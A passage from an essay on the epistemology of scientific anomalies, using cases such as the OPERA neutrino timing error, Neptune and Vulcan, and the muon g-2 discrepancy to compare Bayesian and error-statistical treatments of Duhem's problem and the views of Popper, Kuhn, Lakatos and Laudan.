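Repeating a measurement a hundred times on the same apparatus guards against chance but, as the first row shows, not against a fault in the apparatus. A single measurement made another way is much stronger evidence. But with the higher error rate drawn from particle physics, even two fully independent measurements would bring R only to about 3 per cent, and a third measurement would bring it to about 80 per cent. Those figures don't account for the size of the readings. Error is less plausible if two methods agree closely on an unexpected value than if both are merely too high.

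A failed replication is just as informative. Suppose the second team's reading matches T's prediction. If R is true, the second measurement must be the faulty one, and the error must happen to produce the value T predicts. If the chance of that is also one in 10,000, the probability of R falls back to about one in a million, where it began.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that pass through rock almost undisturbed. These came from CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away, a distance light covers in 2.4 milliseconds. The result had a significance of six sigma, and if it was right, a central assumption of Einstein's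 theory of relativity was wrong.

It also rested on a great deal of data. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), the collaboration's own account, describes 15,223 neutrino events. The team had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres and synchronised the clocks at the two sites to within a few nanoseconds. The most obvious weakness was statistical. CERN produced the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, far longer than the effect, so nobody could tell when a particular neutrino had set out. The team had to compare the shape of the proton pulses with the spread of arrival times.

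CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses in late 2011, which let OPERA time neutrinos one by one. They still seemed to arrive early. This was a good test of the statistical method, but the new measurement used the same cable and clock as the old one.

Giacomelli (2013), a member of the collaboration, describes how the team traced the anomaly in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*. In early December 2011 the team checked the 8.3-kilometre cable that carried the time signal from the surface to the underground laboratory. A poor connection at the end of it was delaying the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. This was more than enough to explain the anomaly. Once the team corrected for it, the neutrinos appeared to travel slower than light, as though they were heavy particles. A second error, from a miscalibrated clock in the data system, had offset part of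 the delay.

The team could also date the fault using muons, which are particles produced by cosmic rays. About twice a week, a muon flew almost horizontally through OPERA and then through a neighbouring detector called LVD. Years of records showed that the timing difference between the two detectors had shifted in August 2008 and stayed shifted until the end of 2011. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) puts the shift at about 73 nanoseconds, the same as the delay in the cable. It also reports that ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, had timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses, and that their speed was compatible with that of light.

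After correcting both faults, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early. The statistical and systematic uncertainties were about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, so there was no longer any sign that the neutrinos were faster than light. OPERA repeated the measurement in May 2012 with better timing. A second paper with the same main title, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), gives a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 0.4 and 3.0.

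The thousands of events made chance a poor explanation, but the timing of every event depended on the same bad connection. Someone who had put the chance of an undetected timing error at 1 per cent in September 2011 would have had good reason to favour that explanation, even without knowing where the error was.

### When the prediction is wrong

Many anomalies are gaps between a measured number and a calculated one, so a mistake in the calculation can create an anomaly even if every instrument works perfectly. One of the cases Bailey lists involves the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The value recommended by an international committee shifted by 6.5 sigma between 2006 and 2010 because physicists had made a mistake in some of the smaller terms of a long theoretical calculation.

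A much older example concerns the Moon's orbit, which is slightly oval. Its farthest point from the Earth, the apogee, moves around the sky by about 3 degrees a month. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that Newton's law of gravitation accounted for only about half of this motion. Two of the best mathematicians in Europe, Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert, had found the same shortfall. Clairaut proposed keeping Newton's force, which weakens with the square of the distance, and adding a small force that weakens with the fourth power, so that it would matter for the Moon but hardly at all for the planets.

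Nobody can solve the motion of the Moon exactly under the pull of both the Earth and the Sun, so all three men had used approximations. They worked out the largest effect of the Sun's pull and assumed the later corrections would be small. Clairaut withdrew his proposal in 1749, after he carried the calculation further and found that the next corrections nearly doubled the predicted motion, which made Newton's law agree with the Moon's observed motion. Euler later confirmed this with his own method. The agreement of three excellent mathematicians had been weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had all stopped at about the same point in the approximation.

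The muon's magnetism is a more recent and less clear-cut case. A muon resembles an electron but is about 200 times as heavy, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength, written g, is slightly more than 2, and the small excess depends on every kind of particle that can affect the muon, including any that physicists have not discovered. In 2021 the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab combined its first result with an older one from Brookhaven National Laboratory and found an excess 4.2 sigma larger than theorists had predicted. Data published in 2023 widened the gap from that prediction to about five sigma, and many physicists hoped that an unknown particle was responsible.

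The measurement has held up well, but the prediction has not. The most difficult part of the prediction involves particles affected by the strong nuclear force. The 2020 prediction took this part from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. In 2021 a group of theorists calculated it directly on supercomputers and got a prediction much closer to the measurement. Then in 2023 a new collision experiment in Novosibirsk got results that conflicted with the older ones. When the theorists responsible for the consensus prediction revised it in 2025, they relied on the supercomputer calculations and set aside the collision data because of this conflict.

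The gap was 251 ± 59 in 2021, in units of 10^-11. After the revision and Fermilab's final result, both in 2025, it was 38 ± 63, which was no longer significant. But nobody had explained why the collision experiments disagreed. Clairaut could show exactly what he had left out, whereas the muon discrepancy went away because theorists changed their minds about which input to trust. The new prediction was also less precise than the old one, so a smaller discrepancy could still be there.

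### Whether this reasoning could dismiss any discovery

Any measurement might contain an undetected error, so a defender of T could explain away any anomaly. Jaynes gives an example of educated people making this mistake. When Laplace was young, they dismissed true reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, because there were few witnesses and the idea seemed absurd to anyone who knew mechanics.

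For most discoveries the worry is exaggerated, because error is a serious rival explanation only when R is very improbable to begin with. If R had started at 10 per cent in the worked example, instead of one in a million, the same single reading would have raised it to 99.9 per cent. The hypothesis that the Higgs boson existed also started with a fair chance, since it was the last undiscovered particle predicted by the standard theory of particle physics. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, questioned physicists in the autumn of 2011 and found them rather undecided about whether CERN's collider would find it. That December, teams at two of the collider's detectors reported an excess of events that might have been the particle, but the probability of a chance fluctuation was still too high to claim a discovery. By July 2012 each team had a five-sigma signal, and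 physicists quickly agreed that they had found a Higgs boson. The detectors were not fully independent, because they shared an accelerator, but a hypothesis that starts with a fair chance doesn't need fully independent evidence.

Even when a rival hypothesis starts at one in a million, a claim of error is also a hypothesis that people can test. A loose cable would cause a particular delay, which someone can measure. If the cable is at fault, muons will show the same delay but a detector with its own timing system will not. Suppose the team in the worked example spends a year on such checks and finds nothing, which reduces the chance of an undetected error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The probability of R then rises from 1 per cent to about 43 per cent, without any new measurement of the anomaly. A critic who still blames error needs a much stranger error than before, and should give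 it a correspondingly lower probability.

People can check only for the errors they think of. An earlier CERN collider had been running for about five years when physicists improved their monitoring and found unexpected variations in its magnetic field. After a long investigation, they traced the variations to current leaking from a nearby electric railway and flowing through the beam pipe. Nobody had considered trains as a possible source of error. Independent replication is so valuable because it also protects against errors nobody has thought of, as long as the second laboratory doesn't share their cause.

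Both replies have worked in practice. A fall of meteorites at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine, and it changed educated opinion, including Laplace's. Jaynes and his student Larry Bretthorst developed a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and at first other researchers did not believe them. Jaynes thought they would have immediately believed a claim of a 50 per cent improvement. The two gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing, and researchers came to accept it.

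Scientists may also look for errors only in results they dislike. Bailey found that physics measurements agree better when they are published close together in time, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence the results. If a team checks its cables after an anomalous reading but not after an expected one, it will remove the errors that count against T and keep those that favour it. The published record will then make T look better supported than it is, and a real anomaly may take longer to appear.

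Sometimes nobody finds the error. Bailey describes a measurement of Planck's constant at the American standards institute that disagreed with the others. The institute brought in a new research team to check every component, but it never found the cause. Later measurements by the same group were not anomalous.

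## Dividing the blame between a theory and its assumptions

Suppose every check on an anomalous measurement finds no error, so E almost certainly happened as reported. If E contradicts what T and A jointly predict, logic alone doesn't show which of them is at fault. Duhem made this point about physics. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) quotes his conclusion that the physicist learns something in the group of hypotheses is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to all our beliefs about the world.

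Premise 2 of the argument from an anomaly is that T is at fault. To support it, people need both the failed prediction and grounds for trusting everything in A, though they tend to treat the failed prediction as enough. The couple with the cellar door, for example, would have to rule out the latch, the draught and the cat before blaming physics.

### A planet that existed and a planet that did not

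William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers soon had trouble predicting where it would be. When Alexis Bouvard published tables of its motion in 1821, he could not find an orbit that fitted both the recent observations and the older ones, made when observers had mistaken the planet for a star. He blamed the old observers and dropped their data. Within a few years Uranus was departing from his new tables too.

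The English astronomer George Airy suspected that gravity might not exactly follow Newton's inverse-square law so far from the Sun, which would have put the fault in T. Others suspected an unseen planet farther out. The fault would then lie in A, which included the assumption that astronomers had counted every body large enough to matter.

John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France independently calculated where the unseen planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 a letter from Le Verrier reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle looked that night and found Neptune within one degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

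Le Verrier also studied Mercury, whose perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, advances by about 574 seconds of arc a century. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these. In 1859 Le Verrier announced the discrepancy, which he put at 38 seconds, and later work raised it to 43. He proposed that an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, orbited between Mercury and the Sun. That same year a French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun's face. Le Verrier visited him and accepted his report, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan.

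Other people reported sightings over the next two decades, but nobody could use them to work out an orbit and find the planet again. Le Verrier died in 1877, still convinced the planet existed. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the Sun during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 and didn't find it.

In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity makes the perihelion advance, on each orbit, by an extra angle of

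6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, e is a measure of how oval the orbit is, and c is the speed of light. For Mercury the formula gives about a tenth of a second of arc per orbit, or 43 seconds per century, since Mercury completes about 415 orbits in that time. Astronomers already had values for every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

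### What astronomers could know beforehand

In 1859 the anomaly in Mercury's motion looked much like the earlier one in Uranus's. Newton's law had failed to predict a planet's motion in both cases, despite its long record of success, and astronomers had recently resolved the Uranus anomaly by finding a missing planet. Uranus had been the farthest known planet from the Sun and Mercury was the nearest, so both anomalies came from the edge of the range over which astronomers had tested the law.

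Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, points to one difference that astronomers could have seen at the time. The errors in Uranus's predicted position formed a pattern that changed over the years, and Adams and Le Verrier used it to work out the direction of the unseen planet. Mercury's anomaly was a single number, which fitted a light body close to Mercury, a heavier one close to the Sun, or a scattering of dust.

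Even for Uranus, the two men needed some luck. Both assumed that the new planet was at least a fifth farther from the Sun than it is, so the orbits they calculated gave roughly the right direction for it in the 1840s but were increasingly wrong for dates further from that decade.

Astronomers could also work out how easily they might have overlooked each planet. Neptune would be faint and slow, so it was unsurprising that nobody had noticed it among the stars. But Vulcan would regularly cross the face of the Sun and should be visible during eclipses. The lack of sightings was already weak evidence against Vulcan in 1859, and that evidence grew with every failed search.

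They could not know that the correct explanation was a theory nobody had thought of. Someone who blamed Newton's law in the 1890s would have been right, but the available alternatives were also wrong. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance raised to the power of about 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, which was enough to produce Mercury's extra motion. About a decade later, Ernest Brown's improved calculations of the Moon's orbit ruled this out. So premise 2 was true of Mercury, but anyone who concluded from the anomaly that Hall's law was correct would have been mistaken.

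### Putting numbers on the blame

Many Bayesians think probabilities can divide the blame where logic can't. Jon Dorling proposed the standard treatment in 1979, and Mayo (1996) sets out his calculation in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* in order to criticise it. Dorling's example concerns the Moon, which appears from ancient eclipse records to be gradually speeding up. In the nineteenth century Adams found that Newton's theory accounted for only part of this acceleration.

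Dorling takes T to be the relevant part of Newton's theory and A to be the assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, so the days grow longer and the Moon seems to speed up when people time it in days. He gives T a probability of 90 per cent and A 60 per cent, as a rough description of what a scientist of the time might have believed, and assumes that the two are independent.

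He also supposes that no plausible rival to Newton's theory would lead anyone to expect the observed acceleration, so E has only a very small probability if T is false and A is true. If A is false, E is 50 times as probable, whether or not T is true. The table uses 0.1 per cent for the smaller probability, but only the ratio of 50 affects the result.

| Case | Before | Probability of E | Product | After |
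|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 36% | 5% | 1.8% | 89.7% |
| T false, A true | 6% | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| T and A both false | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The probability of T has fallen from 90 per cent to 89.7 per cent, while that of A has fallen from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Although the anomaly contradicted T and A jointly, almost all the blame falls on A.

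### Why a well-tested theory loses so little

The philosopher Alexander Pruss applies the same method to a theory with a stronger record, giving T a probability of 0.999 and A a probability of 0.9. The lower figure is realistic because A usually combines many claims about equipment, outside influences and mathematics. If A consists of ten independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.9.

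Pruss treats T and A as independent, though he admits that they rarely are. He then needs the probability of E in each case.

- If T and A are both true, E is impossible.
- If A is false, anything might happen, so E gets 0.5 whether or not T is true.
- If T is false but A is true, E gets only 0.1.

The last figure is low because the evidence for T is also evidence that T's predictions are close to the truth in most cases, even if T itself is false. For example, engineers still trust the predictions Newton's theory makes about bridges, although the theory is false.

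If T is true, E can happen only if A is false, so P(E | T) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If T is false, A may be true or false, so P(E | not T) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. E is therefore only 2.8 times as probable if T is false as if T is true, even though T and A together rule it out. The odds in favour of T start at 999 to 1, and dividing them by 2.8 gives about 357 to 1, or a probability of 0.997.

The result is sensitive to two of the inputs.

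| Probability of A | Probability of E if only T is false | T afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A fall in T's probability from 0.997 to 0.990 more than triples the chance that T is false. The change in A's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 matters far more. A defender of T can blame A only while A is open to doubt, so people who want an anomaly to count against T should test the latch, the cable and the arithmetic.

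Pruss also concludes that 0.1 is reasonable only where people have already tested T thoroughly. A strange result in an undergraduate physics laboratory is almost no evidence against an established theory, because everyone expects the usual predictions to hold there even if the theory is false. Conditions at the centre of our galaxy differ so much from those physicists have tested that a false theory may well fail badly there, so 0.5 may be a better figure. But Uranus and Mercury both lay at the edge of what astronomers had tested, and Newton's law survived the anomaly in Uranus's orbit but not the one in Mercury's.

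In the bottom row of the table T has lost half its probability, but the table doesn't show how much of that goes to R. Suppose R starts with a probability of 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the probability that T is false, and makes E practically certain. Suppose also that the probability of E under the other alternatives to T is still 0.5. After the anomaly T stands at about 50 per cent, the other alternatives share about 49 per cent, and R has 1 per cent. R is about a thousand times as probable as before, but someone who now rejected T in favour of R would almost certainly be wrong.

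### Whether the calculation can do without likelihoods

Dorling and Pruss both had to say how probable E would be if T or A were false. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens objected that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks Duhem's problem has no solution. Dorling's scientist can clear Newton's theory of blame because he has already decided that E is 50 times as probable if the tides matter. A sceptic about dividing blame could refuse to accept any such figure.

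Strevens's own solution, which Gershman adopts in his work on human reasoning, considers only the effect that E has by refuting T and A jointly. On that assumption,

P(T | E) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)]

The formula rules out the case where T and A are both true and keeps the other cases in the same proportions. It doesn't require likelihoods. T always loses some probability, and the loss is larger when A is better supported and smaller when T is better supported.

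With Pruss's starting figures, the formula gives the theory a probability of 0.0999 / 0.1009, or 0.990. Pruss makes this calculation at the start of his post, as a quick, intuitive thought, then drops it because it ignores the likelihoods. With Dorling's figures, the formula gives 78 per cent for T and 13 per cent for A, so A still loses more probability than T, but T loses much more than in Dorling's version.

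In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks and makes Duhem's problem too easy. Algebra shows that the formula is correct only if E has exactly the same probability when T is true and A is false as when T is false. In Pruss's example those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.14, so the formula lowers T's probability too much. With Mercury, once general relativity is a serious candidate, the formula would lower the probability of Newton's theory too little. General relativity made an advance of 43 seconds nearly certain, while Newton's theory with some unknown extra matter could have given almost any figure.

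Strevens noted that his formula fails when E bears on T in some further way. Such cases seem common, though Gershman thinks they are probably rare, because a well-tested theory will usually resemble Pruss's example and a rival that predicts the anomaly in detail will produce a case like Mercury's. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two solutions, also concludes that Dorling's is preferable. His likelihoods may be guesses, but someone who leaves them out is in effect assuming that they are equal.

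### Redescribing the blame and finding it

Mayo thinks that neither kind of calculation solves Duhem's problem. She calls Dorling's example a homework problem, in which the philosopher already knows that scientists blamed the assumption about the tides and has to find probabilities that give this answer. If we swap the figures for T and A, the same theorem puts the blame on Newton's theory instead. So we can't justify the blame without justifying the probabilities. She also notes that giving T a probability of 90 per cent leaves only 10 per cent for all the alternatives together, including those that nobody has thought of.

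She also objects to A's final probability of 0.3 per cent. Calling A almost certainly false implies that there are positive grounds for blaming the tides, but the scientist had only weak evidence for A and an observation that didn't fit. In her view, this justified concluding only that nobody could yet rule out a mistake in A, and so nobody could yet blame T.

Her alternative, which she calls error statistics, relies on severe tests. A claim passes a severe test if it survives a check that it would very probably have failed had it been false. E shows that T is in error only after A has passed severe tests. To blame A instead, investigators need the claim that A is false to pass a severe test, such as a separate measurement of tidal friction. Without either kind of evidence, they shouldn't blame T or A yet. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, adds that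 even when this method can't establish the cause of an anomaly, it can block some proposed explanations.

Mayo illustrates the method with the eclipse of 1919, when British expeditions measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein predicted a shift of 1.75 seconds of arc. One of the telescopes at Sobral in Brazil gave about 0.9, close to what physicists derived from Newton's theory. Arthur Eddington, who admired Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted mirror. That made supporters of Newton more suspicious, but Mayo argues that nobody treated Eddington's confidence in Einstein as evidence. The argument depended on detailed analysis of the photographic plates, which pointed to the mirror. The OPERA team likewise found its loose cable by measuring a delay, and a physicist who thought Einstein was wrong would have measured the same delay.

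Mayo is right about how people find the fault. They find a loose cable by testing the equipment, not by applying Bayes's theorem, and scientists who published their degrees of belief instead of running those tests would deserve criticism.

Bayesians can still defend the calculation as a rational constraint on how scientists change their beliefs. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that probability theory provides such constraints when the evidence tests several hypotheses only as a group. For example, someone who accepts Pruss's inputs can't consistently say that the anomaly has left T at 50 per cent. To reach that conclusion, they would have to dispute a particular figure, often one that an experiment could help to settle. Hartmann (2024) similarly defends Bayesian methods as a guide to scientific reasoning, though he doubts that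 Dorling's solution would have impressed the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

Interpreting a severe test also requires prior probabilities. When a patient in the earlier medical example tests positive, the claim that the patient is ill has passed a severe test, yet it is probably false because the disease is so rare. Similarly, an auxiliary assumption that passes a severe test can still be improbable if it was very improbable to begin with.

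And sometimes the decisive test isn't available. Between 1859 and the eclipse photographs of the 1900s, astronomers had to decide how far to rely on Newton's law without knowing whether there was something inside Mercury's orbit. Following Mayo's method, they would have correctly blamed nothing yet and kept looking. But the method gives no estimate of how much confidence they should have kept in Newton's law in the meantime, whereas the Bayesian figures give a rough one.

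### When a rescue is ad hoc

People who blame an auxiliary assumption usually have to say what is true in its place, and critics may call the replacement ad hoc. Gershman calls an auxiliary assumption ad hoc when it entails unconfirmed claims designed specifically to accommodate contrary evidence. By this definition, the hypothesis that Neptune existed was ad hoc until Galle saw the planet, and Gershman uses it as a standard example. In his Bayesian analysis, "ad hoc" is just a label for hypotheses with a low prior probability and a high likelihood, and good ones differ from bad ones only in these two values.

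This is useful because it shows what to ask about an attempt to rescue a theory. Neptune's prior probability wasn't very low, because astronomers had found a new planet in 1781 and several asteroids since. The Neptune hypothesis never fitted the stricter definition of "ad hoc" well, because that definition also requires a lack of independent support.

Costa explains how the likelihood penalises a rescue that somebody could have adjusted to fit almost anything. He compares two explanations of the errors in Uranus's position: random noise, and a planet whose pull could have had a wide range of strengths. The data favour the planet over noise by a factor of

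(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²]

The number λ is larger when the strength of the planet's pull could have varied more widely relative to the noise, and z measures how strongly the errors follow the pattern that a planet in a given place would produce. Suppose λ is 100. The first term then divides the support for a planet by about 10, because the hypothesis leaves the strength of the pull open. If z is 5, the data still favor a planet over noise by about 24,000 to 1. If z is 1, they favor noise by 6 to 1, although some strength of pull would always fit the data at least as well as noise does.

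Costa's formula compares the extra planet only with noise, which isn't enough to support his conclusion that Newton's theory with that planet was far ahead of any rival. The calculation leaves out Airy's suspicion about the inverse-square law. Galle disposed of that suspicion by finding the planet with his telescope.

For Mercury, Costa assumes that unseen matter could have shifted the orbit by an amount centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds of arc a century, and that measurement error was about half a second. The observed 43 seconds then favours general relativity over Newton's theory with unseen matter by about 400 to 1. That is strong evidence, but someone who had thought Newton's theory 10,000 times as probable beforehand would still have thought it more probable afterwards. When Costa adds the failed searches for Vulcan, the ratio rises above 10^17 to 1.

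The second figure is implausibly large because it assumes that the searches' errors followed a bell curve even far from the centre, which real errors seldom do. If there was one chance in a thousand that the searches had missed matter capable of shifting Mercury by 43 seconds, the ratio would be nearer 400,000 to 1. That would still be more than enough to overturn odds of 10,000 to 1, and it better reflects the effect of the searches, which largely ruled out the best explanation of the anomaly under Newton's theory.

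Vulcan was a respectable suggestion in 1859, since it had a precedent and astronomers could test it. It became a bad one as the searches failed and its defenders had to suppose that the planet was smaller, or was really a swarm or dust. Each supposition made the failure less surprising but had only part of the original idea's prior probability.

A change made to rescue a theory can fit the data closely and still be a poor one. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink by exactly the amount needed to hide it. Popper complained that this merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. The same contraction formula appears in Einstein's special relativity, but there it has more independent support, because it follows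 from principles that also explain a great deal else.

Mayo describes a simple way to compare such cases, suggested by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, which is to add to each theory whatever assumption it needs to imply the observation. Both combinations then give E a probability of 1, so the likelihoods cancel and the choice depends on which combination was more plausible beforehand. A defender of Newton therefore has to count the improbability of Vulcan, and the owner of the haunted house has to count the improbability of a ghost that prefers cellar doors.

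Under the same mathematics, any starting belief can survive contrary evidence. Gershman argues that people who explain away such evidence may be reasoning correctly from a strong prior belief, but he accepts that the same process can sustain preposterous beliefs. A man who starts out 99.9 per cent sure that the Moon landings were faked can blame every contrary document on a forger and, by Pruss's arithmetic, remain about 99.7 per cent sure. His mistake is his initial confidence, which none of his evidence justified.

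## How much protection mature and new theories deserve

A physicist who blames an anomaly on a loose cable and a man who dismisses every document about the Moon landings as a forgery are reasoning in the same way. Both give their theory a high starting probability, so both think the evidence is more likely to be faulty than the theory is to be false. But only the physicist's high starting probability is justified. Philosophers of science disagree about what justifies protecting a theory in this way and when the protection should end. The best-known answers come from Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan.

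### Four views of what an anomaly should do

Popper started from the logical point that a theory is false if it implies something false. *Responses to Prima Facie Falsifying Evidence* (2019) gives an ancient example. Herodotus had suggested that female fish conceive by swallowing the male's milt. Aristotle replied that this would require a passage from the mouth to the uterus, and that dissection showed none. In *Some Structural Components of a Theory of Experience*, part of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper describes laws of nature as prohibitions. The conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it.

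He was less strict about what counts as a refutation in practice. In the chapter *Falsifiability*, he writes that "a few stray" observations will hardly lead scientists to reject a theory. They need a reproducible effect, described by a hypothesis that has survived testing, but that hypothesis need not be a rival theory. The claim that neutrinos from CERN arrive at Gran Sasso 60 nanoseconds early would have been enough if it had survived testing.

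Popper also restricted how people may defend T. They may add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system easier to test, and they may not dismiss a repeatable experiment by questioning the experimenter's competence. They also may not rely on a "bare appeal to logical derivations to be discovered in the future". This last rule is too strict, because it would have forbidden Newton's defenders to wait for Clairaut's better calculation of the Moon's orbit.

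Kuhn thought that scientists rarely behave as Popper wanted, and that they could not do research if they did. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) uses "paradigm" to mean a theory together with the methods and model solutions that scientists learn with it. In most research, which Kuhn calls normal science, scientists try to fit nature to the paradigm. They treat an anomaly as a puzzle, and a scientist who can't solve it discredits himself and not the theory, like a carpenter who blames his tools.

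Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, one of Kuhn's examples, was about 15 per cent too low. The discrepancy lasted more than a century without anyone seriously questioning his mechanics. Research on heat explained the discrepancy. Sound compresses air so quickly that the air warms up, which makes the sound travel faster.

According to Kuhn, an anomaly can cause a crisis when it conflicts with a basic principle of the paradigm, blocks something of practical importance such as calendar reform, or resists solution for a very long time. Even then, scientists may solve the problem within the old paradigm or set it aside for a later generation. Kuhn argues that they give up the paradigm only when they have another to adopt, and writes that "to reject one paradigm without simultaneously substituting another is to reject science itself."

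Popper was appalled by Kuhn's account of the normal scientist, whom he called "a victim of indoctrination" and someone to feel sorry for (quoted in Mayo, *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, 1996). If every failure discredits the scientist rather than the theory, it is hard to see how any number of failures could give us reason to doubt the theory.

Kuhn's claim also needs a narrower scope. *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* points out that it is false of ordinary hypotheses, using the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who rejected several explanations of childbed fever in 1840s Vienna before he had a replacement. One was that a priest frightened the women by ringing a bell on his way to dying patients. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to come quietly by another route, but the women kept dying. He could drop this idea and carry on working, whereas an astronomer in 1850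 who dropped Newton's mechanics would have had no way to calculate an orbit. Still, people can keep using a theory while doubting that it is true.

Kuhn is more convincing when he says that nearly every theory faces anomalies all the time. If true and false theories alike almost always have some, the mere fact that T has an anomaly is hardly evidence against it. Critics have to show that T would be unlikely to face this particular anomaly if it were true.

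Lakatos wanted to keep Kuhn's patience without giving up Popper's demand that theories make risky predictions. He assessed research programmes, which are series of theories that share a hard core. Hartmann (2024) explains in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* that scientists leave the hard core alone and deal with anomalies by changing a "protective belt" of other assumptions. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these changes predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed, and degenerating if the changes only account for facts that other people have already discovered.

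His example of a progressive programme with many anomalies is William Prout's 1815 proposal that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so that atomic weights should be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception, and better purification did not remove the discrepancy. A century later, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37. Chemists had wrongly assumed that a chemically pure sample contains only one kind of atom.

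The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme may recover, as Prout's did, so its defenders can always ask for more time. Lakatos accepted that someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided they admit how badly it has done. This is reasonable as advice about what to work on, but it doesn't settle how strongly to believe the programme's claims in the meantime.

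Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) pays most attention to rival theories. An anomaly counts most heavily against T once a rival has solved it, even if T implies nothing about the matter. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, does not imply that the planets all go round the Sun in the same direction. Descartes had explained this by supposing that a whirlpool of matter carries them round, so his followers could count the fact against Newton. Newtonians got their own explanation later, when Kant and Laplace proposed that the Sun and planets had formed from one rotating cloud.

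Laudan presented these "non-refuting" anomalies as a new discovery. Henry Krips disputes this in *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"* (1980), arguing that more traditional views can accommodate them. The law of likelihood certainly can, since under it a fact counts against T whenever a rival makes that fact more probable than T does. Laudan's rule is therefore a good guide to choosing between T and R, but a worse guide to how far we should trust T, because T can also lose probability to alternatives nobody has thought of.

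### What maturity contributes

People call a theory mature for several different reasons, which have different effects on how much an anomaly should count. In the set-up that Pruss uses, where T and A together rule out E and are independent of each other, the anomaly divides the odds in favour of T by

1 + [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E | T false, A true) / P(E | A false)]

A theory's record of success raises the odds that this number divides, and the variety of that record matters as much as the amount. Suppose T passes ten different tests, each of which a false theory would have an even chance of passing. The ten passes favour T by 1,024 to 1. If the tests are repetitions of one experiment, so that any theory that passes the first will pass the rest, they favour T by only 2 to 1.

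Maturity also brings well-tested auxiliary assumptions, which make T more vulnerable, as physicists in the 1920s found with the conservation of energy. Some radioactive nuclei emit an electron, and the electrons from one kind of nucleus should all have had the same energy. Instead, their energies ranged from almost zero to a maximum. One possible explanation was that they all started with the maximum energy and lost varying amounts inside the sample.

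In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested whether the energy missing from beta decay stayed inside the sample by measuring the heat the sample gave off. If it had, they should have found about a million electronvolts per decay, but they found only about a third of that. Niels Bohr then became willing to consider that energy is not conserved in these decays. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried the energy away, and physicists detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Conservation of energy survived, but by 1930 almost the only other assumption its defenders could reject was that nothing else came out of the nucleus.

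If T is mature, it may also be protected because its predictions would stay nearly right even if it were false. Pruss's low figure of 0.1 rests on this kind of protection, which gives no reason to think that T is exactly true.

A mature theory may also have survived a long search for alternatives. Hartmann sets out a "no alternatives argument" showing that this can count in its favour. Suppose there is an even chance that a theory T is the only one that fits the existing data and meets scientists' other requirements. Suppose also that T is 90 per cent likely to be true if it is the only such theory, and 30 per cent likely if there are several. T's overall probability is then 60 per cent.

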